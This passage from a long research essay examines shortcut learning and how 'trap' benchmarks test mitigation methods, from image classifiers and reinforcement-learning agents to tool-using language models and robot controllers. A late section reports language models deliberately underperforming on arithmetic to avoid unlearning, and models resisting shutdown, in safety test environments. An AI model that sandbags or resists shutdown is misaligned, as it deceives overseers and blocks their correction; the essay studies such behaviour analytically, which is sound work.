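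$$w_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the small network assigns to the correct label. A large network then trains on the weighted examples, with the weights in each batch scaled to add up to one. It therefore learns little from pictures that the small network finds easy.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using all 45 pairs of classes. They planted a cue in 30% of each class's training pictures, either a three-pixel line in the corner (red for one class, blue for the other) or a faint noise pattern. The small network had one convolutional layer with four filters. After ordinary training, the large network did very well when the cue was right and badly when it was swapped between the classes. After weighted training, its accuracy was similarly high whether the cue was right, swapped or absent.

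This result depends on the small network. Dagaev and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could use the weights alone to identify the pictures with a planted line. It was right 91.5% of the time with the small network's weights and 70.0% of the time with weights from a network as large as the final one. 70.0% is the score it would get by calling every picture ordinary.

It also helps that only 30% of the pictures contain the planted line. If every picture had it and the small network were equally confident about all of them, the weights would all be equal, and scaling them within each batch would turn the method back into ordinary training.

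The method also helps less when the small network can learn the real task. Dagaev and colleagues found that the benefit was generally smaller for pairs of classes that are easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships. They suggest that the small network had learned some useful features for these pairs, so the weighting made the large network less likely to learn those features. They acknowledge that no simple procedure guarantees a suitable small network.

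They also propose using the small network to check for shortcuts. If it does nearly as well as a large one, the dataset may contain a shortcut. On a version of Colored MNIST, the small network scored 97.0% and the large one 99.9%. But on plain grey digits they scored 90.8% and 99.6%, so a small network can also do well because the task is easy. Anyone using this check still has to decide how small a gap is suspicious.

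### Unlabelled data separate two rules

When a cue matches the label perfectly in training, DivDis and D-BAT look for a second rule that also fits the labelled data, using unlabelled examples on which the two rules might disagree.

DivDis ("diversify and disambiguate") trains a network with several output layers, each giving its own answer. All of them have to fit the labelled data. On the unlabelled data, a penalty pushes their answers to be statistically independent, and a second term keeps the overall mix of answers close to that of the training labels. The user then chooses one output layer using a few labelled examples.

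D-BAT trains its models one after another. The first gets ordinary training, and the second has to fit the same labelled data while giving different answers from the first on the unlabelled data.

Suppose the first rule is the shortcut, and a share $q$ of the unlabelled examples are conflict cases. With two possible answers, the intended rule disagrees with the shortcut on exactly that share. D-BAT encourages disagreement on every example, so its target matches the intended rule when $q$ is 100%. For DivDis, if each rule gives both answers equally often, the statistical dependence between them, measured in bits, is

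$$I(q) = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

The dependence is zero when $q$ is 50%, so a balanced set like the Waterbirds test set would suit DivDis. If the unlabelled data had 5% conflict cases, like the Waterbirds training set, the intended rule's dependence would be 0.71 bits out of a maximum of 1. The penalty would then push DivDis away from the intended rule.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), by Benoit and colleagues, proves that in a simple two-dimensional task, a version of DivDis that learns its rules one at a time finds the intended rule only when the unlabelled data are balanced. On the same balanced data, D-BAT finds the exact opposite of the shortcut, a rule that doesn't fit the labelled examples. D-BAT's penalty becomes infinite if both models assign probability 1 to the same answer on a single example, so no finite weight on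 the labelled data can outweigh it.

A researcher could therefore make either method win by choosing the unlabelled data. In practice, users could estimate the share of conflict cases by labelling a small sample, but only if they knew the cue. They could also train the model directly on those labels, so a fair test should compare the method with direct training.

### Someone has labelled the cue

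GroupDRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, needs a label for the cue as well as the class of every training example. It divides the data into groups $g$ by class and cue value, and minimizes the average loss on the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y)) \mid g\big].$$

At each step, the algorithm measures the loss on each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and updates the network using the weighted loss. On Waterbirds, this gives more weight to waterbirds on land while the network still misclassifies them. But if the network can memorize all of them, the loss on every group will approach zero and reweighting the groups will have little effect.

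Last-layer retraining, also known as deep feature reweighting, assumes that a network has already learned the intended features through ordinary training and only combines them incorrectly. The user keeps all but the last layer of that network and fits a new last layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. This can't help much if the earlier layers never learned to recognize the bird.

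Idrissi and colleagues studied a simpler alternative, SUBG, which discards examples at random until all groups are the same size and then trains normally. On Waterbirds, this would leave 56 images per group, or 224 of 4,795. SUBG is a fairer baseline for GroupDRO than ordinary training is, because it uses the same cue labels as GroupDRO, while ordinary training uses none.

Li and colleagues compared these methods on UrbanCars. The next table shows the results when the methods had labels for the background but not for the object. Each of the last three columns is the first column minus a reported drop.

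| Method | Data like the training data | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.8% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 29.3% |
| GroupDRO | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| SUBG | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |

With labels only for the background, all three methods did better than ordinary training when the background was wrong and worse when the object was wrong. The loss was small for last-layer retraining and large for SUBG. The results reversed when the methods had labels only for the object. SUBG then scored 32.9% when the background was wrong, compared with 82.2% for ordinary training.

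Given labels for both cues, GroupDRO scored 75.2% on pictures where both cues were wrong, SUBG 64.8% and last-layer retraining 44.5%, compared with 28.4% for ordinary training. SUBG is weak here because it cuts all eight groups to the size of the rarest, which make up 0.25% of each class, and so keeps only 1% of the data. Its accuracy on data like the training data fell to 71.1%. Li and colleagues rank methods by how far accuracy drops when the cues are wrong. By that measure SUBG beats GroupDRO (6.3 points against 16.4), although it gets fewer of the pictures with wrong cues right.

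Two fine-tuning methods for language models, both from 2025, need a description of the unwanted concept or behaviour instead of a label on every example. In concept ablation fine-tuning, the user identifies directions in the model's internal activations that represent an unwanted concept and removes them during fine-tuning. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and omits it when people use the model. The model is meant to learn to behave that way only when asked. Both methods still need somebody to recognize what is unwanted. If the designers of a trap plant a correlation and then use a description of it when applying the method, the trap can show whether the method suppresses a known cue but not whether its users would have found that cue.

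### There is only one shortcut

UrbanCars shows why suppressing one cue can make a model rely on another. If a method makes the background useless, the network still has to separate the two classes, and the object beside the car may be easier to use than the car's shape.

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested this with six small language and number tasks. Each task contained two planted cues. The known cue, a particular word or number, was given to the mitigation methods. The hidden cue, a match between parts of the two inputs, was not. The table shows results for BERT before and after applying a method that reduces the weight of examples the known cue already explains. This method uses the same formula as the small-network method. If a model ignores the hidden cue, its predictions would agree with that cue about 50% of the time.

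| Task | Agrees with hidden cue, before | After | Accuracy without either cue, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first numbers of two lists | 53.4% | 59.0% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Compare the sums of five numbers | 60.6% | 90.4% | 83.0% | 80.1% |
| Test whether a sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 68.7% | 99.5% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 75.0% | 99.9% | 67.6% | 67.1% |
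| Follow "and" and "or" | 63.7% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Work out what a pronoun refers to | 72.7% | 100.0% | 50.2% | 51.1% |

In all six tasks, the method almost completely removed reliance on the known cue but increased reliance on the hidden one. A second method, product of experts, had the same effects. It trains the main model together with a model that uses only the known cue, so the main model gains little by learning that cue too. A third method, which makes the model less confident on examples with the known cue, increased reliance on the hidden cue in only three of the six tasks.

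Ravichander and colleagues found the most complete switch on tasks that BERT could not learn, such as divisibility, which makes sense because the hidden cue was the only useful signal left. But the "and" and "or" task shows that a model can switch even when it has learned the intended rule. BERT answered 99.7% of those questions correctly when neither cue was present, yet followed the hidden cue 90.4% of the time when it was there. Conflict cases for the hidden cue would reveal this, but a test that only leaves out the cues would not.

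When the known cue was the only one in the data, the same reweighting raised accuracy on comparing first numbers from 86.7% to 95.5% but left accuracy on divisibility at 50%. So suppressing a shortcut can help only if the model is able to learn the task. Most of these experiments used artificial data with at most two cues, and natural data may contain many more.

Li and colleagues also looked for the switch on ImageNet, a large collection of natural photographs in 1,000 classes. They found that many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, a cue nobody had planted. When they added a similar watermark to every test picture, a standard network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Even CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, did 12 to 16 points better on cartons with the watermark. They also found watermarked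 cartons in a large web dataset used to train some versions of CLIP.

The evidence that suppressing one cue strengthens another is much weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. On ImageNet, retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures reduced reliance on texture, but the accuracy gain on watermarked cartons rose from 30 points to 36. The validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so that rise amounts to three pictures. Training with added watermarks cut the overall accuracy loss from the watermark from 25.4 points to 5.8, while the accuracy loss on a background test rose only from 5.19 to 5.34. On UrbanCars, the methods with incomplete labels often made the unlabelled cue's effect two to four times as large.

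Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture and learns how much weight to give each one on a new picture. On UrbanCars it lost only 5.9 points when both cues were wrong. But the researchers made the altered pictures by swapping backgrounds and objects between the classes, and these are exactly the cues that the designers had planted. The method drops the assumption that there is only one shortcut, but it assumes that the user can list them all. The researchers say it is for known shortcuts.

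### Finding the cues automatically

If users can't list the cues, software might do it for them. Beyond the screening test described earlier, *UNMASK* uses a language model to suggest surface patterns and write a short program to detect each one in a text. It keeps the patterns that predict a label in each of two separate parts of the data. It also rewrites examples to remove a pattern while preserving their correct label, and measures whether the classifier becomes less likely to predict the label associated with that pattern. The programs then sort the training data into groups for methods such as last-layer retraining, so nobody has to label the cue by hand.

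On MNLI, UNMASK found ten patterns. Its tests indicated that BERT relied on nine of them and that RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, relied on six. Neither model appeared to rely on the pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label, which pairs "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The test for that pattern had only 27 distinct examples, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

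The best mitigation method depended on the dataset. In CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, the cues included mentions of religion and race. Last-layer retraining with UNMASK's groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy there from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with a published 70.1% for groups labelled by hand. On MNLI, the same approach lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%. A version of product of experts did best on HANS, raising BERT's score from 52.4% to 65.0%, but reached only 64.7% on CivilComments. The UNMASK researchers suggest that last-layer retraining worked on CivilComments because BERT's fixed features already separated toxic comments from others well enough, whereas the cues in MNLI are spread across three labels and are harder to correct in the last layer alone.

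Just Train Twice had opposite effects on the two language models. The researchers trained both on MNLI and tested them on HANS, and then, without further training, on film reviews and news topics.

| Test | BERT, ordinary | BERT, Just Train Twice | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 52.4% | 58.2% | 74.5% | 72.5% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 81.2% | 83.2% | 81.2% | 84.2% |
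| News topics (AG-News) | 66.8% | 54.2% | 57.6% | 66.5% |

The method helped BERT and hurt RoBERTa on HANS, but did the reverse on news topics. These are averages of three runs, and BERT's scores on news topics had a standard deviation of 15.8 points after the second training, so its apparent loss there could be chance. RoBERTa's gain is more convincing because its scores varied by only one or two points. The researchers suggest that RoBERTa's mistakes on the training data are harder cases, and that giving them more weight worsens its existing weaknesses. That could explain the small drop on HANS, but not why RoBERTa improved on the other two tests.

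The researchers couldn't run Just Train Twice on CivilComments, a natural dataset where ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of only 59.0%. BERT got about 3% of the training comments wrong, which left too few mistakes for the method to learn from.

### When a matching trap is fair evidence

A defender of these methods can correctly reply that every method needs assumptions. Lin and colleagues proved that inputs and labels alone can't identify the unreliable cues, so a method that assumed nothing could not work. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) make a similar point about the repeated finding that no method beats ordinary training across a range of datasets. Each method relies on different assumptions, so each should do well under different conditions.

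Jiang and Teney propose choosing the method according to the data. They built many datasets that varied in size and in the kind and degree of shift, ran five training methods on each, and trained a classifier to predict which methods would perform close to the best. Two of the five balance the groups by repeating examples from small groups or discarding examples from large ones. They report that following the classifier's choice gave a lower worst-group error on new datasets than always using any one method. In their main setting, though, the user has to supply labels for the suspected cue, and Jiang and Teney expect the classifier to work only for shifts like those it was trained on.

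Results on a trap that satisfies a method's assumption are therefore fair evidence for a conditional claim, such as "if a small network can learn the shortcut and not the task, this weighting reduces reliance on the shortcut". Dagaev and colleagues' results support roughly that claim. They predicted that the benefit would shrink when the small network could learn more of the task, and they could check this across 45 pairs of classes. Planting the line in the corner was justified because they needed to know which pictures contained the shortcut.

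The same result is weak evidence that the method removes shortcuts in general. To support a claim about a particular application, researchers would need to show that the assumption holds there. For Just Train Twice, they could inspect a sample of the first network's mistakes to see whether they are mostly conflict cases or mostly mislabeled examples. For GroupDRO, they could label a second plausible cue and check that reliance on it hasn't risen. They should also give the baseline the same information as the method. If GroupDRO gets cue labels and a balanced validation set, data balancing should get them too, and only the difference between their results is evidence for GroupDRO's more complicated algorithm.

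## Traps for agents: learned goals and learned tool use

A classifier that follows a shortcut gives wrong answers, but an agent, which chooses a series of actions, can follow a shortcut and still avoid obstacles and find good routes to the wrong place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralization. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. An agent in a new environment can also lose its skills and get stuck or move at random. Goal misgeneralization can be worse, because an agent that keeps its skills can do more damage.

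To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$ (the sequence of its states and actions). One is that something pursuing a goal produced the path, and the other is that a fixed table of responses did. The probability of the path under the first explanation is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $R$ runs over the possible goals and $\eta(R)$ is how plausible each one was beforehand. The second probability, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is the same kind of sum over tables of responses. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy walking to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for a policy that moved at random until it met a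 memorized route. The sums are too hard to compute for larger games, where the researchers propose a goal that fits the behaviour and check it with further tests.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. (This is Rohin Shah, not the Shah of the simplicity-bias experiments.) The definition also requires that the model could still do the intended task in the new setting after a little tuning. A "goal" here is a task that the model performs well, and the model doesn't have to represent it internally or want anything.

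### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for the coin and none for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

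The researchers then varied how often they placed the coin randomly in training. When they did so in just 2% of the levels, the agents missed the coin and ran to the end far less often, and more random placement helped further. The researchers report the rates only in a graph. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) presented an earlier version of the work on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter, adamShimi, read the graph as showing a threefold drop at 2%. adamShimi also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as random placement became more common, so the extra variety seems to have had some downside.

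The drop is large given how little the agents had to gain. An agent that always runs right can miss the coin only on the 2% of levels where the coin has moved, so it loses an average of at most 0.2 of the 10 points available per level.

The agents' behaviour also fitted a rule other than "run right": they might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so "run right" was the better description. But the network's second output, the critic, which estimates future reward during training, was highest just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to it. The same network had therefore learned two different wrong cues, one for choosing actions and one for predicting reward.

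An earlier analysis of a published CoinRun agent's network had suggested that the agent had learned to seek the coin, because its critic assigned value to the coin. But when jbkjr and Langosco moved the coin, that agent ignored it too. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the earlier analysis, pointed out that the agent had trained on a slightly different version of the game, so more had changed at test than the coin's position. He still had no doubt that reaching the end of the level best described what the agent was trying to do.

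### Keys and chests, and following an expert

In CoinRun the misleading cue matches the intended goal perfectly in training. The match is looser in the keys-and-chests task, which Langosco and colleagues also built. The agent moves through a maze, picking up keys and using them to open chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward. In training there are twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limits the reward. An agent that collects every key and opens the chests it passes will therefore do well.

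During testing, there are twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys are useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. adamShimi suggested an alternative, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". Only this second rule would send the agent straight to the remaining chests once the maze had no keys left.

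Shah and colleagues describe an agent trained on a task that nobody had designed as a trap. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a correct order that it didn't know in advance. In training, the environment sometimes contained an expert bot that went to the right spheres, so the agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after it left. At test, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that chose a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. It received a penalty for each wrong sphere, and its past reward was one of its inputs, so it had the information it needed to stop following the bot.

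When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This loss of capability did less harm, because an agent that does nothing collects no penalties.

### Was the CoinRun result built in?

Many readers took CoinRun as proof that a correct reward can still produce the wrong goal. In the forum discussion, Rohin Shah said he especially liked the example because the agent's capabilities were so clearly robust while its objective was not. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin, so the designers' only mistake was their choice of levels.

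A sceptic can object that the designers built the result into the tasks. Running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward on every training level, so the agent can't learn from training which one is meant, as with shape and position in the star-and-moon pictures. No one raises this objection in the forum comments, but Langosco and colleagues accept its premise. They write that the CoinRun and maze tasks are underspecified, which makes the failure unavoidable if the learner's own tendencies don't match what the designers intended.

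One of their mazes makes the objection even more convincing. They trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure only if the designers meant "line" and not "yellow thing". The training gave the agent no way to tell which they meant, and a person might well choose the gem too.

I think both sides are right, but about different claims. A single counterexample, even a contrived one, refutes the claim that a correct reward is enough to produce the intended goal. But CoinRun doesn't show how often the failure will happen in tasks that nobody designed to produce it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work, noting that they deliberately designed many of their examples to fail. They suggest varying the features that stay fixed in training and counting how many cause this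 failure.

Some results also go beyond what the designers built in. In another maze, the cheese the agent had to find was always somewhere in the top right region, but not always in the corner. Going to the corner no longer earned full reward, yet the agent still used location as a cue unless the region was quite large.

Shah and colleagues report a similar case in a game where collecting an apple earns a point, touching a monster loses one, and shields destroy monsters. They trained an agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on games of 200 steps. In the longer games, the agent kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and so collected fewer apples. It had earned points for apples and never for shields in training, so it had the information it needed, but an agent that overvalued shields would still have done well there.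 Agents trained on games of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200.

### What a fix on CoinRun proves

Any proposed fix for CoinRun has to work better than simply moving the coin in a few training levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each level. The resulting agent also found coins placed elsewhere in the level. A rule that ignored coins in the first 80% of the level would have fitted the training equally well, so the learner's tendencies helped here, although they had hurt in the original task.

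Suppose a new method produces an agent that seeks the coin, without moved coins in training or any other information about the goal. The swap that Lin and colleagues made with coloured digits works here too. If the designers had wanted the agent to reach the end of the level, with the coin as decoration, the method would still produce a coin-seeking agent. Success on CoinRun alone would show that the method favours visible objects over directions. That preference may often be useful, but it isn't a way of finding out what the designers meant.

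Other methods could succeed by getting more information. For example, a method might use unlabelled levels with moved coins to detect that two possible goals now lead to different places, then have a person choose the right one. The person's answer supplies what the reward left out, much as a few labels do for DivDis. Ordinary training should therefore get the same information in any comparison.

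A method could also choose its own training levels, spending more time on those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If one level in 1,000 has a moved coin, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.01 points per level on average, but it can lose all 10 on that one level. Looking for the largest shortfall would therefore find a problem that barely affects the average. But if the level generator never moves the coin, there is no shortfall to find. Success would therefore show that the method makes good use of rare conflict cases, but not that it works without them.

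The score also needs a baseline, since an agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Shah and colleagues found that their original agent earned almost the same reward when they made the moved coin invisible, so it was probably not steering towards the coin. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. A claimed fix should be compared with such a baseline, because an agent that merely wandered more would also pick up more coins.

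### Agents that fail on easier games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on easier versions of Atari games, because an agent that has learned the intended rule can still fail a harder test. The paper's software, HackAtari, changes the games by overwriting values in their memory. In Pong, for example, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, and earlier work had found that agents use the paddle's position to estimate where the ball is. HackAtari can freeze that paddle while the ball is travelling towards the agent, which shouldn't trouble a player who watches the ball.

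The researchers compared six kinds of deep reinforcement learning agent with about 130 people on 15 games, each with one modification. The people practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes before playing both versions. They scored higher on the modified version of 13 games, slightly lower on one, and clearly lower on *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the maze had changed. Even IMPALA, the agent whose performance fell least, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

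These figures exaggerate how often agents fail, because the researchers chose games on which most agents had already done worse and on which they expected people to do as well or better. On a broader set of about 30 modifications to 17 games, every kind of agent still did worse on average, but IMPALA stayed above expert human level. The people in the study were not experts, so they had more room to improve.

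Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents relied on shortcuts. Independent evidence supports this in Pong, but in other games a fall in score could have another cause. An agent that has never seen a motionless car may do badly because the picture is unfamiliar, even if it has learned the right rule for moving cars. Changes of colour hardly affected agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels, which suggests that some of the failures came from unfamiliar images. These agents still did badly on most changes to how the games work. A conflict case would be more informative than a frozen paddle. If the testers put the opponent's paddle at the wrong height and the agent moved to match it, we would know which cue the agent was using.

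### Language models that call the wrong tool

In a language-model agent, a shortcut can affect an intermediate step and still leave the final answer correct. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The 1,000 training questions were half factual and half mathematical. They added a cue to every factual question, such as a tag that looked like a reference to a web index, and then tested the model on maths problems with and without the cue.

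On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model searched the web in 40.1% of cases with the tag and 0.9% without it, though searching was no use for these problems. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so anyone who graded only the answers would hardly have noticed the extra searches. Another cue, an instruction to put the answer between special tags, produced fewer extra searches on these problems but lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%.

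In other runs, the researchers added programming cues to the maths questions, but these did not have a similar effect on the use of Python. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model improved a lot at the factual questions during training but hardly at all at maths, so it had no newly learned habit for the cue to trigger. When they put the programming cues on the factual questions instead, searches on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 points, so the cue's apparent meaning also mattered. Their explanation about improvement is plausible, but it rests on comparing one task that the model learned with one that it didn't.

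The researchers also varied the correlation strength for the answer-tag cue. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the search rate on two sets of maths problems.

| Share of cued training questions that went with search | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

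The shortcut nearly disappears somewhere between 80% and 70%. Yang and colleagues used only one cue and trained only one model at each strength, so we shouldn't treat this as a general threshold. Classifiers can also behave differently, as the parity experiments showed.

To remove the shortcut, the researchers had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. A correct answer normally earns 1, so a correct answer with two unnecessary searches earns no more than a wrong answer with none. The cue's effect on searching fell to between 0.0 and 0.3 points, and accuracy on the maths problems stayed about the same or improved.

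This works by directly rewarding the choice of tool, which the original reward did not do, but it requires a judge that can tell when a tool is necessary. All the results with the new reward are for maths problems, where the right number of searches is close to zero. A model that had stopped searching would do equally well on them, so a fuller test would check that the model still searches when a factual question requires it.

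### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, studied robot controllers that receive camera images and a written instruction. In one simulated setup, they trained each controller on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. The camera angle alone was therefore enough to identify the task. At test, they paired the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other.

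The researchers recorded both how often the robot carried out the instruction and how often it attempted the task that matched the camera angle, so the design separates two kinds of failure. The table gives averages over three training runs, before and after a fix they call task scrubbing.

| Controller | Did the instructed task, before | Attempted the cue's task, before | Did the instructed task, after | Attempted the cue's task, after |
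|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4% | 45% | 64% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 4% | 17% | 64% | 0% |
| MiniVLA | 0% | 100% | 26% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 99% | 48% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 0% | 100% | 28% | 28% |

All six were trained on the same ambiguous data, yet the rate at which they followed the camera angle ranged from 0% to 100%. Building ambiguity into the training data therefore doesn't determine how a particular learner will resolve it. A low shortcut rate also doesn't show that a model has learned the intended task. SmolVLA never followed the camera angle, but it completed the instructed task only 10% of the time when the instruction and angle didn't match, compared with 62% when they did.

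Task scrubbing adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the image features, while the image-processing part of the controller learns to make this difficult. A classifier trained afterwards could still recover the task from the images, but the features keep changing during training, so the instruction becomes a more reliable guide to the task than they are. One of the three π0.5 runs still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time, and π0.5's average success when the instruction and angle matched fell from 66% to 45%.

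The fix also worked on a physical robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right. When both the cup's colour and a towel in the background indicated the side, SmolVLA-V1 followed these cues in every crossed trial before scrubbing and in none afterwards. When colour was the only cue, the model followed it in 17.5% of trials before scrubbing. These results come from one training run per condition.

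The scrubbing strength has to be set separately for each controller, and Gerigk and colleagues chose it using results from the crossed test. The same practice, test-domain selection, made IRM look good on Colored MNIST. They say that choosing the strength without crossed examples remains an open problem.

### Leaving several explanations open

The passable wall in CoinRun was useful because moving the coin had left two possible explanations for the agent's behaviour. Gerson and Aditya, who have built more than 20 test environments for language models, recommend building in this kind of ambiguity from the start. They want to know why a model did something bad, for instance whether it was scheming or just confused. Their first principle is that the behaviour should have several plausible causes, or no obvious one, so that investigators have to find evidence that distinguishes between the explanations.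 They also advise choosing behaviour that is hard to predict from the model's training, giving clear instructions, avoiding hints that push the model towards the behaviour, and keeping the situation realistic.

In their main test, a model has to answer arithmetic questions, and a file tells it that if it scores above 50%, its developers will make it unlearn things instead of deploying it. DeepSeek R1, which could score nearly 100%, scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. R1 might have been protecting itself, but the prompt also said that the developers wanted to find out whether the model could be deployed. R1's written reasoning often quoted that sentence and concluded that the developers wanted a low score.

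Gerson and Aditya rewrote the prompt and the file in two ways to remove this confusion. R1's rate of low scores fell to 6.5% with one version and 4.2% with the other, close to the rate of ordinary mistakes. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to 0% with the changes. Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion about the instructions fully explained the behaviour.

That conclusion is probably too strong, because each rewrite changed several things at once. Besides removing the misleading sentence, both made the file longer and the warning less prominent. One labelled the warning as something for models to ignore, and the other moved it into a list of past changes at the bottom. A model that did care about being deployed might have scored well because it overlooked the warning or took it less seriously.

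A better test would leave the warning where it was and state explicitly that the developers want the highest score the model can get. If the model still scored low, confusion about the instructions would be a poor explanation. Palisade Research's experiments on models that resisted being shut down came closer to such a test. When the instructions said that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the models stopped resisting, even when told they would be wiped and replaced.

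## What makes a trap benchmark unrepresentative

Whether a trap benchmark is representative depends on which models, data and changes people want to draw conclusions about. Waterbirds might be a fair test for software that sorts bird photographs, if backgrounds predict the class about as well in those photographs as in the dataset. It could still be a poor guide for a hospital choosing a training method for X-rays.

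### Representative design and construct validity

Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about whether experimental situations are representative. Egon Brunswik complained that his colleagues sampled people carefully but generalized freely from whatever situations they had set up in the laboratory. As Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) explain in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, his alternative was representative design, which means sampling situations at random from the environment you want to draw conclusions about, or building artificial ones that keep its properties. In one study, an experimenter followed a student for four weeks, stopped her at random moments, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, which gave 180 situations that the experimenter had not arranged.

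Brunswik thought that ordinary experiments distort the environment by tying together variables that vary separately in nature, or by separating variables that go together. A factorial design, which tests every combination of values equally often, removes the natural correlations and can produce combinations that never occur in nature. The Waterbirds benchmark has both distortions, because its training set strongly correlates the type of bird with the background and its test set removes that correlation. Its test accuracy therefore applies to an environment in which half of all waterbirds live on land.

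Sampling real situations is slow, so Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond proposed building artificial ones with the same formal properties: the number of cues, their values and distributions, their correlations with each other, and how well each predicts the answer. For a study of road safety, he and his colleagues described 40 real highways by ten cues, mostly taken from highway records. Trap designers could use the same list of properties, but they would have to add availability, or how easily a network can extract each cue, because a cue may be much harder to extract from one kind of image than from another.

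Even researchers who believe in representative design rarely achieve it. Dhami and colleagues reviewed 42 studies in Brunswik's tradition that used invented cases, and 33 of them used factorial designs. The evidence that representative design changes the results is also mixed. Of nine studies that compared people's judgments on representative and unrepresentative cases, six found differences and three did not.

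*The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics* (2005) stresses that both the participants and the situations should represent the populations researchers generalize to. In machine learning, the participants are models, so a result from a small network trained from scratch may not apply to a large pretrained one, even if the pictures are natural. An essay from the Brunswik Society (2022) contrasts Brunswik's approach with loose talk of "real life". Listing an experiment's variables, rather than just calling it realistic, makes clear which generalizations it allows.

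A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure, which is a separate requirement from being representative. The usual Colored MNIST test is not a valid test of shape recognition, because a model can get the top score by inverting the colour rule. Testing with random colours fixes that, but it doesn't make coloured digits any more like hospital data.

### Crediting the wrong method and condemning the wrong learner

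An unrepresentative trap can lead people to credit a method that won't help in practice, or to fault a learner that would do well there. Earlier sections described several methods that got undeserved credit, such as those given a description of the planted cue, but undeserved blame is easier to miss.

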